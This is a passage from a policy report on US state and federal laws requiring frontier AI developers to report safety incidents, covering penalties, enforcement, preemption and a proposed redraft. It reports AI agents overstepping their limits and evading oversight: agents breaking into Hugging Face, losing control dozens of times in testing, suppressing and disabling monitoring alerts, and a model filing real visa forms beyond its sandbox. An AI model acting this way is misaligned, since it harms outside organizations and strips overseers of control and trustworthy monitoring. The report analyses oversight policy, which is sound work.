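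The penalties apply slightly less clearly to the 24-hour emergency warning, because the penalty clauses punish a failure to "report" an incident, while the emergency provisions tell the company to "disclose" it. A company could argue that these are different acts. A court would probably disagree, because the emergency duty is in the same section as the ordinary one, and because the argument would leave the most dangerous failures to disclose without a penalty.

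If a company concealed three incidents that both laws cover, California could seek up to $3 million. New York could seek up to $7 million if the second and third count as "subsequent" violations, but the company might argue that a violation is subsequent only if it follows a court's decision on an earlier one. Neither law adds a daily penalty for lateness, so once a company has missed the deadline, the maximum is the same on day 20 as on day 200, although a judge could treat the longer delay as more severe.

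Private citizens cannot sue for these penalties, and in California neither can district attorneys. New York's act also states that it creates no private right of action. SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation but doesn't mention other private lawsuits, and California courts rarely infer a right to sue that a statute doesn't provide. A company that lost money might sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices, but it would have to show that the missing report, not the incident itself, caused the loss.

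### Smaller developers have a duty but face no penalty

SB 53 requires "a frontier developer" to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause begins with "a large frontier developer". New York's law has the same mismatch.

A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors and train a model above the computing threshold before selling anything. If the model escaped and injured someone, the start-up would have to report the incident in both states, but neither state could collect a penalty under its AI law if the start-up failed to report. The size test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would be exempt from these penalties until 2028.

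California lawmakers wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a good reason to spare a small company from writing a long safety framework, but it hardly justifies letting the company ignore a duty to send four short items. A small company that has trained a frontier model also may not be behind the frontier.

California's Attorney General might still sue a smaller developer under the Unfair Competition Law, treating the breach of SB 53 as an unlawful business practice. The developer would reply that lawmakers had deliberately exempted it. The state's argument has some support because SB 53 makes the duties it imposes cumulative with those under other laws, but nobody seems to have tested the argument.

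### The penalties compared with revenue

The smallest company subject to these penalties has annual revenue of just over $500 million, or about $57,000 an hour. It takes in California's maximum penalty of $1 million in less than 18 hours and New York's $3 million in a little over two days. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in 53 minutes.

The penalty is still far larger than the cost of writing the report. A company that stays silent is more likely to do so because it fears the consequences of reporting, such as a leak or a delayed product. Suppose it expects those consequences to cost $5 million and thinks the states have a 1 in 10 chance of discovering the incident on their own. If each state could impose up to $1 million, the expected penalty would be at most $200,000. The two maximums would have to exceed $50 million combined for silence to have a higher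 expected cost than reporting.

This calculation leaves out the damage from being caught. An incident report stays confidential, whereas a lawsuit over a hidden incident would make public both the incident and the attempt to hide it. For a company that sells its models to hospitals and banks, that publicity could do more harm than the penalty.

### How a state could learn of an unreported incident

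A higher penalty would not help if nobody outside the company knew about the incident. Sometimes the company doesn't know either. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the case against OpenAI, recounts OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

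Both reporting duties have a weakness because they depend on what the developer knows. A company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents, so it has fewer to report. The state could penalize the company for poor monitoring only if the company had promised better monitoring in its published framework.

An Attorney General can subpoena documents, but first needs a reason to ask. California had one after the break-in. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The public therefore did not know about at least 53 incidents, about two-thirds of the total. Most were probably not reportable, since a loss of control counts only if it injures someone, but we can't confirm that from the number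 of incidents alone.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knew about and answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office. According to Mission Local, members of Congress had also demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success.

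If the complaint is accurate, a large state legal office struggled to get a full list of incidents from a company that was already under intense public scrutiny. Cal OES, which cannot compel answers under SB 53, would be much less likely to find an incident that the public had not heard of.

### The Midas Project's allegations

Violations of SB 53's public duties are easier to catch, because anyone can compare a company's safety framework with the risk assessment summaries it publishes for each new model.

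The Midas Project, a nonprofit that calls itself a watchdog for the AI industry, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed it, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported.

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the second accusation, made in September. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework and promised in it to assess every new model for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. The Midas Project found no tiers for any of the next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

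OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explained how its practices met particular legal requirements.

This is a fair answer for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra "critical", its highest level, which probably gave readers as much information as a tier would have. It is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk. If OpenAI carried out the assessment it had promised, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. If it didn't, it seems to have broken its own framework, unless the wording allows for an exception.

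The possible penalty depends on how a court would count violations. Counting one for each release would allow up to $3 million, and counting one for each missing tier would allow up to $12 million. California does not appear to have acted on either accusation.

A penalty could also lead a company to weaken its framework, which it is allowed to change as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. A company that paid $12 million over missing tiers might then remove the tiers.

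### California's investigation and lawsuit

State attorneys general began to act in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in. Fifteen of them, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, told the company to preserve all its material on the subject. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) quotes their letter as relying on "facts already in the public record". They did not need an AI reporting law to write it because they suspected breaches of consumer protection and data privacy laws, which attorneys general enforce across the country, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

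California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico article, reports that he had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI the year before, when he cleared its corporate restructuring. The agreement required OpenAI, among other things, to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model.

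On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it misled its customers and the public about its precautions. The complaint also mentions other targets, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

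Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the break-in and strengthened its safeguards. He said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a good argument for regulating the whole industry, but other companies' failures would not normally excuse OpenAI's.

### The laws behind the lawsuit

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unfair and fraudulent business practices as well as unlawful ones, and public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release on the case from the California Attorney General's Office, likewise summarizes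 the case as one about misleading and endangering the public.

The state could still rely on SB 53, because a claim about unlawful business practices can rest on a breach of another statute. The state's allegations include that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and made misleading statements about safety. SB 53 prohibits this kind of conduct when the policy is the company's published framework or the statement concerns catastrophic risk.

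The remedies may explain why Bonta chose the older laws. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a penalty. Under the older laws, he can also ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, Xinhua reports. It would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. But if a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 customers who had relied on a misleading promise, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant.

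Cal OES has said that the break-in did not meet the threshold, which would also make it harder to argue that OpenAI should have reported it. That opinion does not bind the Attorney General or a court, but OpenAI's lawyers would certainly cite it.

The complaint mentions another discovery that might better support such a claim. In early October, Boone writes, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The monitoring was presumably OpenAI's own. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, but the state would still have to show deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may have filed a confidential report about this with Cal OES.

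### New York's new enforcement unit

New York cannot penalize anyone under the RAISE Act until the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 17 November, the day after California sued OpenAI, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, which EconoTimes calls the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, and James said that hiring had begun.

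The unit will also pursue violations of other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and draft policy proposals. This broad remit should be useful, because a unit that handled only missing incident reports might have nothing to do for years. It could start by comparing each registered company's framework with what the company publishes about its new models, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. If DIGIT passed on an internal-use summary describing a test that the company had left out of its public report, the unit would have grounds to ask questions that no outside watchdog could.

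### Where the action has come from

In the known state action against OpenAI over its agents, attorneys general responded to published accounts and used consumer protection, privacy and nuisance laws that would have applied without SB 53. No incident report is known to have prompted an investigation.

SB 53 may have helped indirectly. Its publication requirements let outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, and a false promise about safety can support a case under the Unfair Competition Law. For the break-in itself, the older laws were also better suited to the state's goal of changing how OpenAI runs its tests.

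But these laws work best when an incident has an outside victim or contradicts something the company told the public. If a model secretly copied itself within its developer's systems, it would not harm customers or break into anyone else's computers, so a consumer protection or nuisance case would be hard to build even if the Attorney General heard about it. A duty to report is the state's main legal means of learning about such an event, and a company that ignores it risks a penalty of at most $1 million in California.

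## Federal substitutes, preemption and the Illinois channel

On 1 January 2027, the day New York's RAISE Act takes effect, Illinois will become the third state to require reports of critical safety incidents. Federal reporting could replace these state duties. Each state can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of its own, or Congress can preempt (override) the state laws.

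### Illinois's SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act defines a critical safety incident by the same four categories as the California and New York laws, so it probably wouldn't have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in either.

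| | Illinois |
|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (a single agency) and the Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Emergency deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Who may receive copies from the state | The General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies |
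| First annual summary | Due 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Unlike New York's rule, the Illinois rule does not mention the company's own determination that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot argue that the 72 hours start only when its safety committee makes that determination.

The Illinois Attorney General receives every incident report directly and is the only official who can sue for these penalties. California's Attorney General sees a company's report only if Cal OES passes it on. The Illinois arrangement should make late or incomplete reports easier to catch, though companies' lawyers may write more guarded reports.

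Illinois's limits on sharing resemble California's. The list of recipients leaves out other states and local governments, and the sharing clause covers incident reports but not internal-use summaries. Illinois also made a drafting error like New York's. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the protections for those employees are in Section 20.

The biggest addition is that, from 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and send the state a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident. But each framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and an auditor who compared that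 description with the company's internal records could find an unreported incident. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

### How a federal standard can replace a state report

All three laws contain a substitution clause, which works in four steps:

1. The state office designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
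2. A developer declares to the office that it intends to follow the federal document.
3. Meeting the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's reporting duty.
4. Failing to meet it violates state law.

The developer can withdraw its declaration. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies, for example, because a new administration has weakened it.

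The fourth step can turn voluntary federal guidance into a legal obligation. Suppose the US Department of Commerce publishes guidance asking developers to report incidents within 48 hours, and Cal OES designates it. A developer that has declared it will follow the guidance and then reports an incident on the fifth day has violated SB 53, although it would have had 15 days without the declaration.

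The clauses differ in what the state keeps. The California terms below come from the text on Counsel Stack and the New York terms from the New York State Senate:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the office designate a qualifying federal standard? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the federal standard require independent audits? | No | No | Yes |
| What does following it replace? | The state's incident-reporting rules | The state's incident-reporting rules | The whole act |
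| Must the developer send the state a copy of its federal report? | No | Yes, at the same time | No |

The last row matters most. If a developer in California used the federal substitute and then reported that a model had deceived the developer's staff, Cal OES might never learn of the incident, and its annual summary would then omit it. Cal OES could ask the federal agency for the report, but SB 53 cannot require a federal agency to respond.

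DIGIT would get its copy when the federal government did. It might learn more than it would under New York's own rules, since a federal report might have to explain the cause of an incident in addition to the four standard items. Cal OES could refuse to designate any federal standard that did not provide it with copies, because under SB 53 it only "may" designate one.

In both states, companies would still have to send their internal-use summaries.

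Cal OES has had little to designate so far, and Congress has not yet passed a law requiring these reports. In early 2026, Mintz's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* described New York's clause as one that companies could use if a suitable federal rule emerged. A future federal rule might qualify in one state but not the other. A 15-day deadline would match California's, but DIGIT could hardly call it equivalent to New York's 72 hours.

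### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, the White House issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national approach to AI. It directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy, and the department set up an AI Litigation Task Force to do so.

Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order itself does not preempt or suspend either state's law. Without an act of Congress, the administration would generally have to persuade a court that a state law was invalid, for instance because it placed an undue burden on interstate commerce. That would be difficult to argue about a requirement to send a few sentences to a state office.

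SB 53 may not have been a priority for the administration. Mintz notes that a leaked draft of the order mentioned it, but the final version named only Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. As of February 2026, the task force had not publicly targeted any state's law. The states have gone ahead despite the order.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could end the state duties outright. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, then spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to LawAI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and in June 2026 they released a discussion draft that combined federal safety rules with three years of preemption.

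Its successor is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, the main AI safety bill before Congress. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July and the House referred it to two committees the same day.

The bill would bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the ban is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the sponsors clearly mean to displace those three, even though the summary also describes the ban as applying to "new substantive obligations", which might suggest that existing laws would survive.

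In return, the federal government would learn about more incidents than the states do now. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same four categories, but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control. The conditions for reporting deception would stay almost the same.

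The Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable as a loss of control, and many of the other losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California's investigators might have been too. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and the definition would matter much more without the injury requirement. If the term is read broadly, a company might have to report every agent that briefly did something nobody had asked for.

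A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive the reports. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which no state office can do. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report 30 days late could cost a company $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in each of the three states.

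State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and enforce the reporting rules, even in states that have never passed an AI safety law. Cal OES and DIGIT would no longer receive mandatory reports and would have to get copies from the attorneys general or the Commerce Department.

Laws that apply to every industry would remain, so California could probably continue its consumer protection case against OpenAI, and employees in New York could still use the state's general whistleblower law. It is less certain whether SB 53's employee protections, which apply only to frontier developers, would remain.

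Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that preemption would take effect immediately, while the private auditing market the bill relies on would take years to build. Incident reporting could have a similar but shorter gap. If the state duties ended when the president signed the bill, a developer might have nowhere to send a mandatory report until the Commerce Department appointed the Under Secretary and set up a form. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal channel opened.

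### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In June, the company asked Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil (2026) in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*.

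The two positions are consistent only if the draft is rigorous enough, and its critics argue that it isn't. The draft would affect the three state channels in much the same way as the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that both would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The main difference is in what the government could do after learning of a risk. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. To block the model, the department would then need a federal court order, and the court would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

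Hashim also criticizes the draft because it never lets the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could strengthen the rules. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### One national channel or several

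Supporters of preemption usually object to a patchwork of state rules. The December 2025 order claimed that 50 sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups (UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). The law firm Skadden said the Illinois law adds to such a patchwork (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

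So far, this objection is weak for incident reporting. Few start-ups train frontier models, and the three states define an incident the same way. A developer can satisfy all three by sending nearly identical reports to four offices within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states have "effectively created a national compliance standard".

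The objection would be stronger if each state amended its definition separately, or if many more states passed such laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Expertise is a better reason to want a federal channel. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to be the central actor when a risk involves national security, because states often lack the necessary resources, expertise and political legitimacy. If a company reported that its model had helped someone make a nerve agent, federal weapons specialists could judge how serious the help was, while Cal OES might have only two people to read the report. The states are allowed, but not required, to forward such reports to the federal government.

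One reason to keep state channels is that a single office can fail. If the Commerce Department left a serious report unread, or a new administration lost interest in AI safety, a state with its own copy could still ask questions. This concern is realistic, since CSIS writes that the federal government had turned against state regulation of frontier AI for fear that it would slow development. States have also acted while Congress was still debating. And if an AI system interfered with a hospital or a power grid, state and local agencies would have to handle much of the emergency.

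Congress could get most of the benefits of both by setting one national definition, form and deadline, and requiring developers to copy their reports to the state offices, as New York's substitution clause already does. Sending copies would take a developer almost no extra work once it had written the federal report. The FRONTIER Act's provision for attorneys general is a partial version of this requirement, but Cal OES also needs the reports because it would have to coordinate California's response to a disaster.

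## Proposals to widen what must be reported

Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI, Governor Newsom, California lawmakers and several research groups have called for AI companies to disclose more. They disagree about how serious an event must be before companies should report it and who should receive the report.

### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026, in the last days of California's legislative session, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 in a LinkedIn post. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

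In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), proposed requiring developers to send prompt written notice to organizations affected by certain security incidents. The requirement would apply if a model in development or evaluation got around another organization's security controls without authorization and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. Lehane also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but wrote that OpenAI was still working out which incidents that should cover.

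Under the proposal, the notice would go to the victim, which has no right to one under either state's law, but not to Cal OES, so the state would learn little. The proposal would not cover the message boards that OpenAI's agents used from May, because the agents did not break into anyone else's systems by using them. It also would not cover a theft of model weights.

OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and, according to The Next Web, supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. When it made the request, 15 state attorneys general had just told it to preserve evidence about the break-in, and it had begun paying for the kind of monitoring it wanted the law to require of its competitors. Business Insider journalist Pranav Dixit suggested another motive, that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and take credit for restraint.

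Nathan Calvin of Encode AI mocked OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed its request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers. On 3 August, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the company attacked, had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks.

### The researchers' proposals

Arnold and Llerena, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, would decide what companies must report by asking what would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest three kinds of information:

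- unexpected events
- signs of advanced capabilities in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking
- failures of safety or security

At the very least, they want companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed.

The second kind could include events that people wouldn't normally call incidents. If a model unexpectedly outperformed specialists at a difficult step in making a weapon, during a test that went as planned, the developer might have to report the result. That information would be valuable, but a requirement to report "unexpected" results is hard to enforce because a company could say it had expected them.

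This is one reason Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have narrow powers to write and revise the detailed rules. The agency could also stop requiring reports of a type of event once it was well understood. They would also give the agency investigative powers, since officials often don't know what to ask until something serious has happened.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organization GovAI, focuses more on what happens after a report. Kara wants developers to report near misses, including those in training, evaluation and internal use, and independent investigators to examine the most serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan repairs and share lessons with the rest of the industry. Kara also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have helped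 Hugging Face when it did not know whose agents were attacking it.

A requirement to report near misses would need to limit what counts as one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the term for events that could have resulted in real-world harm but didn't, which might include almost any mistake by an AI agent with internet access.

The Carnegie guide to SB 53 is less specific about what should trigger a report, but Ziosi and colleagues say the method for triaging incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

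None of these researchers would have to file the reports they recommend, so they may underestimate the work involved.

### Newsom's order and the bills promised for 2027

Newsom gave the most direct instruction to change the definition when he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to make recommendations on several possible amendments. One was to update the definition of critical safety incidents "to include a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those large developers had recently reported.

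Drafters who start from known incidents have a simple test for a definition, which is that it must cover the Hugging Face break-in. But the next serious incident may look different. For example, the order does not mention stolen weights, perhaps because no AI company had recently reported a theft.

The Governor of California announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement does not specify which incidents companies would have to report. It calls for baseline standards for all AI companies. If the reporting duty also covered all of them, far more than a handful of developers would have to report to Cal OES.

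Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). At an Assembly hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the legislature returned (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). Becerra and the legislators have an interest in fixing a law that did not cover the best-known AI incident of the year.

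Newsom signed two related bills in September, but neither changes what companies must report. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

### What New York could do by regulation

Once the RAISE Act takes effect in January, DIGIT could try to adopt a rule requiring reports of model weight thefts, without new legislation. New York agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days, so the requirement is unlikely to take effect before March.

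A rule would likely draw a lawsuit over whether DIGIT was restoring what lawmakers had removed. Keeping the new reports confidential could also be difficult. The act's public-records exemption covers only reports of a "critical safety incident", and DIGIT cannot extend it by rule, so it might have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets.

Penalties are also uncertain, because a company would argue that the act penalizes only a failure to report the incidents it defines. An amendment would solve both problems. DIGIT could recommend one and use a rule in the meantime.

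### A sample redraft

A legislature could keep the four present categories and add a short provision like this:

> A frontier developer must also report any of the following, whether or not anyone is harmed, and regardless of whether the model is in training, testing, internal use or public use:
>
> (a) Someone copies or alters a frontier model's weights without authorization.
>
> (b) A frontier model gains access to another organization's systems or confidential data without permission, and no person told it to target that organization.
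>
> (c) A frontier model gets around a control meant to confine or monitor it, and either changes something outside the developer's systems or continues for 24 hours before the developer stops it.
>
> A developer need not report behavior that it designed a test to produce, unless the behavior affected someone outside the company.

The second half of (b) leaves out ordinary hacking by criminals who use AI. Such attacks are common, and a developer often cannot see them.

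Here is how three cases would come out:

| Case | Present laws | OpenAI's proposed notice | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | No notice | Report under (a) |
| The July 2026 break-in | Probably no report | Notice to Hugging Face | Report under (b) and (c) |
| A minor sandbox fault | No report | No notice | No report |

In the first case, the company would report the theft when it discovered it, without waiting to learn whether the thieves had injured anyone.

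In the second, the agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and nobody had told them to. That is enough for (b), whether or not they deceived OpenAI or made a catastrophe more likely. The exception would not apply, because the attack affected another company.

Paragraph (c) might have led to an earlier report. Mission Local writes that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If the company had understood by the end of that month that agents had been getting around its controls for more than a day, California's 15-day deadline would have expired in mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack. But an engineer might have seen the activity without realizing what it meant.

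For the third case, suppose a badly configured firewall lets a test agent load a public web page, and an automatic monitor ends the test two minutes later. The agent got around a control, but it changed nothing outside the company and the developer stopped it quickly. If the agent had used those two minutes to post on a public website, the developer would have to report the incident.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic that the redraft would probably not cover. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website. Anthropic's testing led to 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anyone can use a public form, so (b) probably wouldn't apply, and (c) would apply only if the model had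 got around a control. Lawmakers could include the case by treating instructions as controls, but agents ignore instructions so often that the number of reports might rise sharply. Leaving such cases out seems better, though it means relying on companies to report them voluntarily, as Anthropic did.

### How many reports the redraft might produce

The incidents publicly known from 2026 suggest at least about ten reports a year. They include the Hugging Face break-in, the hijacked German website, the escape to GitHub, and the cases at Anthropic and Meta that involved frontier models. Another likely example is the June breach of an Australian government health portal, which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses.

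The true number would be higher, since OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 cases happened in one year, five other large developers each had as many, and every case qualified, Cal OES would receive 480 reports a year, or about nine a week. If a quarter qualified, it would receive 120 a year, or about two a week.

Cal OES asked for two positions for this work, or about 440 working days a year. If reading a report and asking the company a few questions took half a day, 120 reports would take 60 days. METR's investigation took 18 working days in total, so ten investigations of that size would take another 180. Two people could do the combined 240 days of work. With 480 reports, the total would rise to 420 days, leaving almost no time for internal-use summaries or for writing up the investigations.

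These figures are rough, and a company running thousands of agents at once could have many more incidents next year than in 2026. The legislature could keep the number of reports manageable by letting companies combine similar events in one report. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which save time and reduce the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. A company could report break-ins individually and list brief escapes in its quarterly summary.

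### The objections

A broad reporting duty works only if developers know what it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with the federal cyber-reporting law of 2022, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But LawAI writes that OpenAI did not report another incident, at RubyGems in May, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

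The redraft mostly avoids this problem because reporting would depend on what happened rather than on how much risk it revealed. Lawyers would still argue about what counts as a "control", but whether someone copied the weights or an agent entered another company's systems is usually a question of fact.

**Cost and competition.** Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said its new security measures required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that requiring such measures could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for staff and monitoring. In 2025, OpenAI similarly warned Newsom that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs.

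This is a stronger argument against OpenAI's proposal than against the redraft, which requires reports but no new monitoring. A small company that trains a frontier model has already spent a great deal on computing power, so writing a few paragraphs about a theft would be a minor expense. Lawmakers could add a monitoring requirement to the redraft that applies only to large frontier developers.

Without a monitoring requirement, a wider trigger gives companies more reason to watch their agents less closely. The 24-hour limit in (c) helps a little, since a company that detects an escape quickly may not have to report it, but it does nothing about escapes the company never detects.

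Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments and would let companies anonymize and combine some reports. GovAI recommends testing safe harbors, which protect companies from some of the consequences if they report early and candidly. A safe harbor should cover only penalties under the AI law. If it also stopped victims from suing, a company that carelessly broke into another's systems could escape liability by reporting the incident to the state.

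Minimum monitoring for large developers would address the problem most directly, and OpenAI's support makes it harder to dismiss as impractical. The redraft would therefore work better with that part of OpenAI's proposal than alone.

A wider duty would give the agencies more sensitive reports that could leak. In California, adding the new events to the definition of a critical safety incident would bring the reports under the existing public-records exemption, but that would not prevent a hack or a careless disclosure by an official. Cal OES does not need working instructions for an escape to know that one has happened, so the legislature could reduce the damage from a leak by allowing companies to leave out the exact technique until they or the affected software maker had fixed the weakness.
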